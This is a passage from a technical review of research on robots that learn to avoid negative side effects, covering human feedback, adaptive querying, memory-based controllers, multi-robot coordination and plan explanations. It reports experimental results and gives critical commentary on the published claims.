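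| Trust may suffer if the problem continues | 34% | 43% |
| Would install something to reduce it | 74% (protective sheet) | 92.5% (pothole sensor) |
| Of those, would pay for it | 64% ($10) | 62% ($50) |

About 48% of all respondents said they would buy the sheet and 57% said they would buy the sensor (the product of the last two rows). The questions were hypothetical, and people may be less patient with water on their own walls. The sensor is also part of the car, so the answers about it aren't evidence that people would rearrange their surroundings. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite a separate 2021 study by Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein as finding that users are generally willing to make small changes.

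According to Saisubramanian's talk, respondents were also willing to give feedback and to accept longer routes, especially in the car. Their willingness to accept longer routes supports the use of slack. But agreeing to give feedback is very different from answering 500 questions about individual moves, and the survey figures don't show how many people would do that.

### Shortcuts in planning that cause side effects

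The robot has to plan again after each round of feedback and each change to its surroundings. Using a reduced model, which ignores some possible outcomes of each action, can speed this up. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) shows that this can create side effects of its own.

One example is a robot on a pavement beside a road. At high speed, it has a 10% chance of sliding into the road. A planner that considers only the most likely outcome ignores this possibility, so its policy has no action for the road. If the robot slides, it has to stop in traffic and work out a new plan. The side effect is planning in a dangerous place. A robot that used the full model would already have an action ready.

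Their remedy is to use the full model only where it matters. A person first describes which states are unsafe for planning, such as those where the robot is on the road. The program then creates small samples of the problem by random walks and solves them to estimate how likely the robot is to reach an unsafe state from each other state. Where the probability is at least 25%, the planner considers all outcomes of every action. Elsewhere, it considers only the most likely one. The full model has to cover the states that lead to danger because the robot can't prepare once it is on the road.

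They tested this on electric car charging, using data from a university campus, and on two standard problems, racing cars and sailing boats. In the charging problem, the unsafe states are those that put the owner's required charge at risk. The table gives averages over the problem instances. "Unsafe replanning" is the number of times the agent reached an unsafe state without an action ready, and "time saved" is relative to planning with the full model.

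| Problem | Method | Unsafe replanning | Extra task cost | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car charging | most likely outcome only | 16.0 | 34% | 40% |
| | two outcomes per action | 8.5 | 35% | 25% |
| | full model near danger | 0 | 8% | 30% |
| Racing | most likely outcome only | 23.6 | 33% | 99% |
| | two outcomes per action | 7.0 | 17% | 80% |
| | full model near danger | 6.1 | 7% | 97% |
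| Sailing | most likely outcome only | 38.0 | 68% | 91% |
| | two outcomes per action | 20.4 | 34% | 67% |
| | full model near danger | 4.1 | 4% | 86% |

The remedy saved 2 to 10 percentage points less time than the fastest method, but it prevented most of the unsafe replanning and brought the task cost much closer to the optimum. Adding a second outcome everywhere took longer and helped less on average, though it led to less unsafe replanning on two of the racetracks. The remedy still left some unsafe replanning in racing and sailing, so it would not be enough where a single case could be disastrous.

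### Going ahead or stopping

The methods in this section differ from those of Zhang and colleagues when the robot can't avoid harm. Zhang's planner stops, whereas a robot with a lexicographic MDP carries out the task anyway, doing the least harm that its slack allows. Continuing is reasonable when the unavoidable harm is minor, such as driving over a rug, but not when it is serious, such as running over a sleeping child.

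When information is missing, Zhang's planner becomes slow because it leaves unknown features alone, whereas the learning robot does damage because it treats its usual plan as acceptable until feedback shows otherwise. Slack limits how much worse the robot can do its task, but nothing limits the harm. With no slack, the robot would cause severe harm to save one second.

Saisubramanian and colleagues accept that when side effects are dangerous, the objectives may have to be reordered to put safety ahead of the task. But their robot lacks information about which side effects exist, so nobody can be sure that they are all mild. A designer could reduce the risk by first forbidding the dangerous actions that people can foresee, with rules like those of Weld and Etzioni, and letting the robot learn only about the rest.

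The order of objectives can also depend on the situation. In the model of Wray and colleagues, a car can put travel time first when its driver is alert, and put self-driving roads first, with no slack, when the driver is tired. A household robot could similarly put the task first in an empty room and safety first whenever a child is present. Someone would have to identify these situations beforehand, and the robot would need a feature indicating whether a child is present.

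## Choosing where to ask and in what form

In the last section's experiments, each robot learned from only one form of feedback. Anand and colleagues developed adaptive feedback selection, which lets a robot choose which states to ask about and switch between forms of feedback as it learns. They published the full version of their paper, *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, in February 2026. It includes a study of people teaching a robot arm.

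The robot again knows its task but nothing about side effects. It has to learn whether each action causes no harm, mild harm or severe harm, which carry penalties of 0, 5 and 10. It then adds the penalty to the task cost with equal weights, so no slack limits how much extra task cost it accepts to avoid side effects.

### What each question costs the person

The robot needs a model of the person with three parts:

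- the forms of feedback the person can give;
- ψ(*f*), the probability that the person responds to a request in form *f*;
- *C*(*f*), the time or mental effort that a response takes.

An expert can write this model, or the robot can learn it from the person beforehand.

Besides approvals, corrections and demonstrations of single actions, the method accepts annotated approvals and corrections, in which the person also says whether the harm is mild or severe. It also accepts rankings, in which the person picks the safer of two randomly chosen actions. The robot then labels the chosen action harmless and the other severe. If both are equally safe, the person picks one at random, and at least one of the labels is false. If just one of the four actions in a state is harmful, three of the six possible pairs contain only harmless actions, so half of all rankings in that state produce a false "severe"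 label even if the person makes no mistakes.

### The four steps

1. The program groups states with similar features into clusters, since harm usually depends on such features. In a simulated city, the clusters might be concrete, dry grass and grass with puddles.
2. It samples a batch of states to ask about, called critical states, and takes more from clusters where the last answers contradicted its predictions.
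3. It chooses one form of feedback for the whole batch.
4. It retrains a random forest on all the answers so far and updates the scores of the clusters and of the form it used.

The robot repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has used up its budget or its predictions are close enough to the answers.

Suppose the batch has ten states and the three clusters have scores of 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The program takes eight states from the first cluster and one from each of the others. It always samples at least one state per cluster, so it can still discover a mistake in a cluster that seemed settled.

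The scores use Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a set of predictions fits what was observed:

*D* = Σ observed share × log(observed share / predicted share), summed over the three labels

The divergence is zero when the shares match. It is large when people often report something that the robot thought was rare.

### One mild harm, labelled severe

Anand and colleagues illustrate the learning with a robot arm that has four possible actions in each state. They write 0 for no harm, 1 for mild harm and 2 for severe harm. At first, the robot predicts that all four actions are harmless.

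| Round | Question and answer | Recorded labels | Prediction after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Annotated approval: the third action does mild harm | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | Plain approval in a similar state: the person rejects the first action | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 1, 0 |

One mild label was not enough to change the prediction in round 1. In round 2, the person could only say yes or no, and the program records every "no" as severe. If the first action would have bumped a cardboard box, which counts as mild, its penalty is now 10 instead of 5, so the robot will accept a detour costing up to 10 to avoid that action.

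The divergence in round 2 compares the recorded shares (three quarters harmless, one quarter severe) with the earlier prediction that everything was harmless. It is strictly infinite, because the robot had given severe harm a share of zero. If the program replaces each zero with 0.01, the divergence is about 0.60 before retraining and 0.30 afterwards. The remaining 0.30 comes entirely from the prediction that the third action causes mild harm, which may well be correct. That action appears as harmless in the record only because nobody had asked about it in the second state.

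Comparing shares also misses some errors. If the robot predicts that moving left is severe and moving right is harmless, but the reverse is true, the predicted and true shares are identical and the divergence is zero. The robot could therefore stop asking while it is wrong about both actions.

### Choosing the form

The program picks the form of feedback with the highest score:

score(*f*) = ψ(*f*) / (*V*(*f*) × *C*(*f*)) + √(log *t* / (*n*(*f*) + ε))

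Here *t* is the number of the current round, *n*(*f*) is how often the person has responded in that form, and ε is a small constant. The second term favours forms that the robot has rarely used.

Anand and colleagues call *V*(*f*) the information gain of a form and say that the robot maximises it. But the formula divides by *V*(*f*), so a higher value makes the robot less likely to choose that form. The formula makes more sense given that they calculate *V* as the divergence that remains after retraining, so a low value means the classifier has learned well from the answers.

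Suppose the person responds to 90% of approval requests at a cost of 1 and to 50% of correction requests at a cost of 3. If *V* is 0.6 for approvals and 0.1 for corrections, the first term is 1.5 for approvals and 1.67 for corrections. If the robot has used both equally often, it asks for a correction. Multiplying by *V* instead of dividing by it would give 0.54 and 0.02, and the robot would ask for an approval.

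However, a low *V* doesn't prove that the robot has learned anything, because answers that only confirm its predictions also leave little divergence. *V* also starts at zero for every form, so the program needs an extra rule to avoid dividing by zero.

### Results with simulated people

The researchers first tested the method in three simulated worlds. In a city, crossing grass did mild harm and crossing grass with puddles did severe harm. In a room of vases, breaking a vase on carpet did mild harm and breaking one on a hard floor did severe harm. Some harm was unavoidable in both worlds. In the third, the robot pushed a box through hazard zones and could prevent all harm by wrapping the box first, at a cost of 1.

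They compared adaptive selection with robots that always used the least demanding form or the one most likely to get a response, and with a version of the method that asked about random states. They also compared it with reward inference, a 2023 method by Ghosal and colleagues that chooses the form according to how reliably the person answers in each. With budgets from 400 to 2,500, adaptive selection reduced harm about as well as the best of these, or better. Stopping early, once the divergence was small, worked about as well as using a budget of 400.

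The published algorithm deducts the cost of a form from the budget once per round, even though the person has to respond for every state in the batch, so a budget of 400 does not mean 400 answers.

The next table shows the average cost of completing the task with a budget of 400. It doesn't include the penalties for harm.

| Robot | City | Vases | Box pushing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No learning about harm | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 |
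| Reward inference | 40.1 | 37.4 | 42.2 |
| Adaptive selection | 64.8 | 52.7 | 48.3 |
| Complete knowledge of harm | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 |

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* says the method does not substantially affect task performance, but in the city the method raised the cost by 79%. Some of that increase was needed to avoid harm, since a robot with complete knowledge also took longer routes. But the cost was 26% higher with adaptive selection than with complete knowledge, so the robot probably made unnecessary detours. Labelling mild harm as severe would cause such detours, though the researchers didn't test that explanation.

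The researchers chose the relevant features for the program, as in the last section's experiments. The city has three valid combinations of surface and puddle, so the three clusters could match the three levels of harm perfectly. Clustering all the states becomes impractical as the number of features grows, and the researchers leave continuous worlds to future work.

The earlier preprint of *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* tested forms of feedback alone and in pairs. Approvals and rankings did considerably better when combined with corrections. The best order depended on the task. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in box pushing, but after them in the room of vases. This supports letting the robot choose the form as it goes, because a designer would rarely know the right order beforehand.

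### Results with real people

Twelve people taught a simulated robot on a grid. They reported that it asked intelligent questions about the states that mattered and that its behaviour improved.

In the main study, 30 people aged 18 to 72 taught a real robot arm to deliver a plush toy and a rigid box across a table of obstacles. Hitting a fragile obstacle counted as severe with the box and mild with the toy, while hitting a sturdy one counted as mild with the box and harmless with the toy. Participants first tried four sample questions in each form and rated the effort it took and how likely they would be to respond. Each then taught the robot under four conditions. Sessions lasted about an hour.

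| How the robot chose its questions | Remaining penalty | Workload (1–7) | Perceived competence (1–9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive selection | 3.83 | 2.34 | 7.04 |
| Reward inference | 5.00 | 2.64 | 6.68 |
| Chosen states, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 2.56 | 5.88 |
| Random states, chosen forms | 11.55 | 2.26 | 5.88 |

Choosing both which states to ask about and in what form to ask left far less harm than choosing only one of them. The advantage over reward inference is much less certain, because the difference is 1.17 and the standard error for adaptive selection alone is 1.21. People also perceived the two methods as similarly competent.

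The evidence that adaptive selection saves effort is weak. Workload differed significantly only between the random states and reward inference conditions. Among the forms of feedback, approvals (2.11) took significantly less work than demonstrations (2.62), and no other pair differed significantly.

On average, participants gave the robot 3.14 out of 7 for asking about the states they considered important and 3.79 for using the forms they preferred. Both averages are below the middle of the scale, but the researchers interpret them as a sign that the questions were relevant. According to the article's text, trust in the robot rose after adaptive selection, but according to the publisher's AI-assisted description of the chart, it fell in all four conditions, so I wouldn't put much weight on this result.

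The study used only plain approvals, corrections, rankings and demonstrations. None of these lets a person say how bad a harm is, so the robot had no direct way to learn that a collision was mild.

Reductions in effort were also hard to measure in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), where a robot told people which part of a task it needed help with. Workload was low in every condition, perhaps because there was no time pressure, and the researchers concluded that they would need harder tasks to detect a difference.

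*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a more careful way to choose the content of each question. For example, someone teaching a robot to carry coffee might consistently keep it away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from people. The robot detects this gap in the demonstrations, shows the person two movements that differ in their distance from people, asks which is better, and explains what to focus on. In simulation, this method did up to 30.8% better than standard preference questions when the robot could ask only a few. In a study with people, both the choice of questions and the explanations significantly improved what the robot learned. Adaptive selection could probably benefit from the same idea, because it chooses its states carefully but picks the actions for approvals and rankings at random.

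### Late and mistaken answers

Anand and colleagues assume that any feedback the robot receives is immediate and accurate. Delay matters little for approvals and rankings, because the robot can wait for the answer, but it matters more when a person is correcting a moving robot. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) found that delays arose naturally while people supervised a simulated robot. Some people didn't react in time, and others waited to see whether the robot would recover by itself.

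In one model, a supervisor takes over once the errors in a recent stretch of movement add up to more than a tolerance α. If a car adds 1 unit of error for each step off course, a supervisor with α = 3 takes over at the fourth step and one with α = 10 at the eleventh. The later correction may teach the car to avoid a tree but not to stay on the road. Zhu and colleagues found that robots learned less from late interventions than from prompt ones.

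One remedy for late interventions is to ask supervisors afterwards roughly how late they were. A program then infers which actions were bad by comparing stretches of movement. For example, a stretch that made a tolerant supervisor intervene must be worse than one that a stricter supervisor let pass. This reduced crashes in simulated driving, but it requires supervisors to make an extra judgement. The arm study largely avoided late interventions because participants saw each proposed action in simulation before correcting the real arm.

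The simulated people in the first experiments chose somewhat randomly, but only among safe actions, whereas real people can approve harmful ones. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) warns that people may give positive feedback for poor performance, and describes a pilot study of whether a robot's cuteness affects this. Training can help. In *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025), people who had received guidance on one skill made 64% less error when demonstrating a second, although the robot's performance on that skill did not improve significantly.

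Some questions are also easier to answer correctly than others. Landolfi, Losey, Sadigh and others developed a way to choose questions that are informative for the robot and easy for the person. Adaptive selection assigns a level of effort to each form of feedback but not to each question, so it treats an obvious comparison as being as much work as a difficult one.

### When people's willingness changes

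The model of the person also assumes that ψ stays the same over time and in every state. The paper's motivating example contradicts this, since someone may be willing to correct a robot in detail near a fragile vase but only to give quick approvals during routine movements. The method can't adapt to such a preference within a round because it uses one form of feedback for the whole batch.

People can also become less willing to teach as teaching goes on. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) tracked the share of people who increased their teaching efforts after positive feedback. Over five rounds, it fell from 54% to 29% in one group and from 47% to 27% in the other. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) notes that cumbersome ways of teaching can tire people and reduce their motivation.

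Adaptive selection handles unanswered requests poorly. If a tired person stops responding to requests for corrections, ψ, *V* and *n* all stay the same for that form. Only the second term of the score changes, and it grows very slowly. The robot may therefore keep asking for corrections, using part of the budget each time. A simple improvement would be to lower ψ whenever a request goes unanswered.

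## Side effects that depend on history or on several robots

People who approve or correct one action at a time can miss harm that no single action causes. A passenger may not mind if a car splashes through one puddle, but may object if it splashes through puddles all the way to town. Two robots can each carry a large shelf through a corridor without bothering anyone, but block the corridor if they arrive together.

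### A car that keeps track of puddles

*Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) deals with non-Markovian side effects, meaning harm that depends on a sequence of actions. In the main example, a car's state records its position and speed, and whether there are puddles and pedestrians nearby. This is enough to plan a route, but it doesn't show how many puddles the car has already driven through. A car that has driven through many puddles and one that has driven through none are in the same state when they reach the same puddle, so a penalty on single actions must be the same for both.

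Adding a puddle count would enlarge the state, which Srivastava (2023) warns in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects* may make even the original task too hard to plan. A designer would also have to know what to count, and people often discover side effects only after the car is on the road. Srivastava and colleagues therefore have a program learn a small separate memory, a finite state controller, made up of a few nodes and the probabilities of moving between them.

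At each step, a labelling function reduces what happened to four yes/no facts: puddle with pedestrians nearby, puddle without pedestrians, high speed, and goal reached. The current node and these facts determine the probabilities for the next node. At the end of the trip, the controller outputs a severity.

Suppose the harm is mild if the car drives fast through two or more puddles, and severe if it ever does so near pedestrians. Five nodes are enough to track this:

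| Step | What the car does | Node afterwards | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | drives fast on a dry road | no puddles | none yet |
| 2 | drives fast through a puddle, nobody nearby | one puddle | none yet |
| 3 | drives slowly through a puddle, pedestrians nearby | one puddle | none yet |
| 4 | drives fast through a puddle, nobody nearby | two or more puddles | none yet |
| 5 | reaches the goal | end | mild |

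If pedestrians had been nearby in step 4, the controller would have moved to its fifth node, "pedestrians splashed", and the final output would have been "severe".

Under the paper's rule, which is harder to track, the harm is mild if the car drives fast through puddles, away from pedestrians, for more than 25% of its route. A controller that kept exact counts of all steps and of fast puddle steps would need 861 nodes for trips of up to 40 steps. Srivastava and colleagues used a seven-node controller, which can only approximate the rule.

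### Learning the memory and planning with it

The program can learn the controller's probabilities from complete trips that people have labelled as harmless, mild or severe, so nobody has to write the controller by hand. It uses expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that repeatedly estimates which nodes the controller probably passed through on each trip and adjusts the probabilities to match.

Someone still has to choose the four facts, and if "puddle" isn't among them, the controller can't learn to count puddles. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) shows that a program can learn a similar memory for multi-stage tasks without a labelling function, though so far only in grid worlds.

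The planner then works with pairs of a node *u* and an ordinary state *s*. The probability of the next pair is

*P*(*u′*, *s′* | *u*, *s*, *a*) = *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × δ(*u′* | *u*, facts),

where δ is the learned probability of moving to node *u′*. The policy can now give different actions in the same state, such as driving fast through the first puddle and slowly through the second.

A controller used as memory multiplies the number of states by its number of nodes. A 15 × 15 grid with three two-valued features has up to 1,800 states, so a seven-node controller raises the maximum to 12,600. This is manageable, but three such controllers, for three unrelated kinds of harm, would multiply the number of states by 343.

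The planner finds the policy by solving a linear program like the one Zhang and colleagues use, with a variable for each combination of node, state and action. The program maximises the task reward while keeping the loss on the task within the slack and the expected frequency of side effects of each severity below a limit the user chooses. A problem with outcome probabilities and such limits is called a constrained MDP.

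### What 75 and 300 labelled trips achieved

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on driving and box pushing. In box pushing, the harm is mild if the robot dirties up to 25% of a rug and severe if it dirties more. The robot can avoid this by wrapping the box in a protective sheet, at a cost of 5.

| | Box pushing | Driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled trips for training | 75 | 300 |
| Labelled trips for testing | 305 | 1,155 |
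| Accuracy with 4 nodes | 67% | 67% |
| Accuracy with 7 nodes | 86% | 89% |
| Accuracy with 8 nodes | 91% | 93% |

They chose eight nodes for box pushing and seven for driving. Without learning about side effects, the robot did severe harm in 95% of 10,000 simulated runs, and the car did so in all of them. With the controller and a limit of zero, neither did any harm at a slack of 20% or 25%. At 15%, the car did no harm, but the planner found no permitted plan for the robot.

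The baseline was the lexicographic planner from the earlier section on learned penalties, which still did severe harm in at least 94% of runs in nearly every test. But it failed just as often when the harm depended on single actions, even with a perfect model of the side effects. It divides its slack among the individual actions, so it never has enough to use the sheet. Its failures are therefore weak evidence about the value of memory. In the box-pushing test, the robot doesn't need a memory to meet a limit of zero, because it can wrap the box every time or stay off the rug. A fairer test would have given a planner without memory the same undivided slack.

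### Judging a whole trip

Labelling 300 trips takes fewer answers than the 500 approvals of single actions in the earlier experiments, but each answer takes longer because the person has to watch a whole trip and remember what happened, instead of looking at one situation. Few people could tell whether a car had spent 24% or 26% of its route driving through puddles. Srivastava and colleagues leave handling mistakes in the labels to future work.

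A label for a whole trip also doesn't show which step caused the side effect. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) examines this problem in a simpler setting, where each state is either safe or unsafe and the evaluator marks a stretch of movement as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. Their program gives every state in a stretch the same label, then treats a state as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe stretches than in safe ones. If a robot passes through a doorway on ten runs and dirties a rug on six of them, the program will treat the doorway as unsafe too.

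With enough data, such mistakes make the robot too cautious but not dangerous. Shorter stretches reduce these mistakes but require more labels. In the driving tasks, Chirra and colleagues had to label every state separately, because an untrained car drove so badly that every long stretch would have been unsafe. To save effort, their program requests labels only for trips that contain enough unfamiliar states. In one comparison it still needed about 1,950 labels, all generated by a script.

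More flexible memories can require far more labels. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, replace the controller with a recurrent neural network, which summarises the past in a list of numbers. One of their rules forbids a robot to spend more than 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. The network classified trips with 97–99% accuracy after training on about 400,000 trips per task, which a script had labelled. A person labelling one task's trips at ten seconds each would need more than 1,100 hours.

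### Robots that are harmless alone

In *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (2024), Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues study robots that push boxes in neighbouring rooms. Some floors make a loud noise when robots in adjacent rooms push at the same time. Each robot can do its task without the others, so it can plan alone, but then nothing prevents the noise.

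If each robot has *m* actions, two robots have *m* × *m* joint actions, because any action of one can be paired with any action of the other. Each additional robot multiplies the number by *m*, so *n* robots have *mⁿ* joint actions.

Distributed coordination avoids searching them all by using the fact that most robots don't affect each other. The total penalty is a sum over small groups:

penalty = Σ *R*(states and actions of group *l*), summed over the groups *l*

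In a row of rooms, the groups are pairs of neighbours. The table assumes five actions per robot.

| Robots | Joint actions | Combinations within pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 625 | 75 |
| 7 | 78,125 | 150 |
| 25 | about 3 × 10¹⁷ | 600 |

The robots find the best combination by exchanging messages, using the Max-Sum algorithm. Suppose three robots work in a row, and the noise when two neighbours push at once carries a penalty of 10. The outer two have to push now to stay within their slack, and the middle one can push or wait. Each outer robot sends the middle one a penalty for each of its options, 10 for pushing and 0 for waiting. The middle robot's totals are 20 for pushing and 0 for waiting, so it waits. In a longer row, each robot adds the penalties it receives to its own and passes on the lowest total for each of its neighbour's actions.

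This gives the exact answer when the links between robots form no loops, as in all of these experiments. Someone has to specify which robots affect each other. The reduction in computation disappears if the groups are large. If each of 25 robots can block the same corridor, they form one group with 3 × 10¹⁷ joint actions.

### Results for four to seven robots

Choudhury and colleagues compared coordination with two alternatives. In one, each robot learns from an equal share of its group's penalty, without communicating. In the other, each robot is assumed to know its own penalty. Coordination left the least harm for every team size. It removed about 60% of the harm with six robots in one experiment and 90% with seven in another.

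The next table shows how much task performance the box-pushing robots gave up on average.

| Robots | Coordination | Equal shares | Individual penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4.1% | 6.6% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 7.5% | 5.2% |
| 6 | 2.6% | 9.5% | 3.7% |
| 7 | 35.9% | 45.7% | 26.4% |

The researchers conclude that coordination uses little slack, but this isn't true for seven robots. The seven-robot team also worked on larger grids, so the increase in slack used may have little to do with the extra robot. The researchers report no run times, and seven robots are too few to show how well the method scales.

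The penalties come from a person who approves or rejects joint actions. Whether one robot may push its box to a given place depends on what a nearby robot is doing, so the person has to see the whole group at once. If each of five robots has 50 states and four moves, there are 200⁵, or about 320 billion, joint situations to ask about. In a longer version of the paper, Choudhury and colleagues concede that people can't be expected to answer a large number of such questions.

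They therefore also tried asking only about situations that came up while the robots worked. With five box-pushing robots, this gave unsteady results, while random questions came close to matching perfect feedback as the number of answers grew. With painting robots that could block a corridor, both ways of asking eventually halved the harm. The experiments assumed that every answer was correct, which is generous for questions about five robots at once.

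### Dividing the blame

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, consider distributed coordination too slow for large teams. In their method, which they presented at a robotics conference in 2025, the robots never plan together:

1. Each robot plans its own task.
2. A central program calculates the penalty for what the robots do jointly.
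3. It divides this penalty among the robots.
4. Each robot plans again, with its share as a second objective after the task.

To divide the penalty, the program asks how much lower it would have been if one robot had been different, for example if it had carried a smaller shelf. It changes one robot at a time, so it doesn't have to try every combination. Each robot's raw blame is

*b* = ½ × (highest possible penalty + current penalty − lowest penalty this robot could have brought about),

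plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The program then scales the raw blame so that the shares add up to the current penalty.

Suppose one, two or three large shelves in a corridor incur a penalty of 6, 10 or 12. Robots A and B each carry a large shelf, and C carries nothing. Without its shelf, A would have lowered the penalty from 10 to 6, so its raw blame is ½ × (12 + 4) = 8, and the same goes for B. C could not have lowered the penalty, but its raw blame is ½ × 12 = 6. The shares of the penalty of 10 are about 3.6 each for A and B and 2.7 for C. C's share is smaller, but it still gives C a reason to avoid a corridor that it wasn't blocking.

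After the robots change their plans, they may encounter combinations for which the program has not yet calculated shares. An extended version therefore trains a model to predict them. The table gives the time in minutes to solve problems with 100 robots. The comparison method is adapted from the caring coefficients of Alamdari and colleagues.

| Task | Joint harm | Caring coefficients | Blame | Blame with predictions |
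| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Underwater sampling | chemicals near coral | 1.1 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Cooking | food near rubbish bins | 121 | 205 | 288 |
| Warehouse | large shelves in a corridor | 9.1 | 12.4 | 19.0 |

Run times grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots. The blame methods left less harm than the alternatives, even when only the most-blamed half of the team changed its plans. But Rustagi and Saisubramanian did not compare these methods with the coordination method of Choudhury and colleagues.

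They also tested two real robots on a map where some harm was unavoidable. The robots were in harmful states 40% of the time without correction, 47% with caring coefficients and 10% with blame and predictions.

The central program needs a penalty for every joint situation, either from its designer or from human feedback. In the simulations, a formula set the penalty based on how many robots shared a feature, such as carrying a large shelf. People could rate these numbers much more easily than they could approve joint actions. With 25 robots in the corridor, each either carrying a large shelf or not, they would rate 26 possible numbers of shelves rather than 33 million combinations of robots. This works only if the penalty doesn't depend on which robots are involved.

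*Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, 2025) leaves for future work the case of teams whose priorities change over time and whose robots can't fully observe the current situation. Avoiding harm that depends on both history and several robots is also an unsolved problem. Shelves that block a corridor for ten seconds may bother nobody, but after ten minutes the people waiting will probably complain. The methods for teams calculate the penalty from the current moment alone, so they can't tell these cases apart without an added record of what the whole team has done.

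## Explaining plans so that people can judge them

In the last section, people could label a car's trip only after it had been driven or simulated. A classical planner works out all the actions in advance, so a person can reject the plan before the robot moves. But the plan doesn't show the alternatives. Someone who sees that the robot will cross the rug can't tell whether it could go round instead, or how much more time or effort that would take.

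In oversubscription planning, the planner can't achieve every goal and has to choose among them. *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning* (Eifler, 2025) presents a planner that leaves this choice to the person. The person looks at a sample plan, asks questions, decides which goals the next plan must achieve, and repeats this until satisfied. If the person asks "Why doesn't the plan leave the rug alone?", the planner lists the goals they would have to give up to get such a plan. Researchers call such answers contrastive explanations because they compare the plan with an alternative the person has in mind.

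### Three wishes and one battery

Suppose a robot has 10 units of battery and a person has three wishes:

- the box is in the study, which takes 4 units across the rug or 7 around it;
- the plants are watered, which takes 5 units and doesn't involve the rug;
- the robot never crosses the rug.

| Wishes | Battery needed | Possible? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| box and plants | 9 | yes |
| box and rug | 7 | yes |
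| plants and rug | 5 | yes |
| all three | 12 | no |

A minimal unsolvable goal subset (MUGS) is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, but dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable. Here the only MUGS is the set of all three wishes, so a person who checked the wishes in pairs would miss the conflict.

Suppose the sample plan pushes the box across the rug and waters the plants, and the person asks why it doesn't leave the rug alone. If *Q* is the set of wishes in the question, the program calculates

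answer = the smallest sets among { *G* without *Q* : *G* is a MUGS, and *G* contains only wishes that are in *Q* or that the plan achieves }

The answer is {box, plants}, which means the person has to give up one of the two. If the answer is the empty set, the wishes in *Q* are impossible even on their own. If there is no such set, the planner could have satisfied *Q* without giving up anything, and left it out only because nobody had required it. This last case helps find side effects that the robot could easily avoid.

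The person can then ask why the wishes conflict. In Eifler's approach, the answer is the smallest change in resources that would remove the conflict, which here is two more units of battery.

| Battery | MUGS |
| --- | --- |
| 6 | {box, plants} and {box, rug} |
| 8 | {box, plants} |
| 10 | {box, plants, rug} |
| 12 | none |

The wish about the rug concerns the whole plan, not just its final state, so the program adds a feature that records whether the robot has crossed the rug. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb rule would protect the rug no matter what that required, but here the person can drop the wish after seeing what they would have to give up to keep it.

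### Two ways to find every conflict

The first method tests sets of wishes one by one, either starting with all the wishes and removing them (weakening) or starting with none and adding them (strengthening). In the example with 10 units, weakening needs only four tests. They show that all three wishes are impossible together but each pair is possible, so every smaller set must be possible too. Strengthening has to test all eight sets, including the empty one. When resources are very tight, though, strengthening usually needs fewer tests because it soon reaches impossible sets.

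Testing each set of wishes means solving a planning problem, and fifteen wishes have 32,768 subsets. Eifler's program therefore builds one compact representation of all the states the robot can reach within its budget and checks every set of wishes against it. This approach solved about 200 more of the 1,443 benchmark problems, on average, than planning separately for each set.

The second method, branch and bound, searches the states once and records which wishes each state satisfies, keeping only the largest sets. It skips a state if everything that still seems achievable from there is already part of a recorded set. For example, once the program has found a plan for the box and the plants, it can ignore any state in which the robot has crossed the rug.

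In the example, the largest achievable sets are the three pairs, each of which leaves out one wish. The MUGS are the minimal hitting sets of the wishes left out, just as blocking sets are the minimal hitting sets of plans. A MUGS must therefore include the wish that each pair leaves out, so the only MUGS contains all three wishes.

Eifler compared both methods with existing oversubscription planners, which only have to find one largest achievable set of goals. The budget was a percentage of the lowest known cost of achieving every goal. The table shows how many of the 1,443 problems each program solved within 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory.

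| Budget | Best oversubscription planner | All conflicts, by strengthening | All conflicts, by branch and bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 1,059 | 1,083 | 1,116 |
| 50% | 828 | 836 | 859 |
| 75% | 748 | 710 | 719 |

Finding all the conflicts was therefore about as hard as finding one best set of goals, which makes sense because that oversubscription planner also searches everything it can reach within the budget. These counts don't show how run times compare on individual problems, though. Testing sets one by one tended to work better than branch and bound with up to about fifteen goals, and worse with more.

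Wishes about the whole plan make the problem harder. Eifler added up to fifteen of them to problems from seven domains. Strengthening solved 75% of 4,155 problems when each wish only required or forbade certain actions, and 62% of 4,322 when the wishes could also concern things like the order of events.

The program can find all the conflicts beforehand and then answer questions immediately. Half of the benchmark problems for which Eifler compared the counts had fewer than about seven MUGS, but one had 74,613, too many for anyone to read.

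### What the explanations did for users

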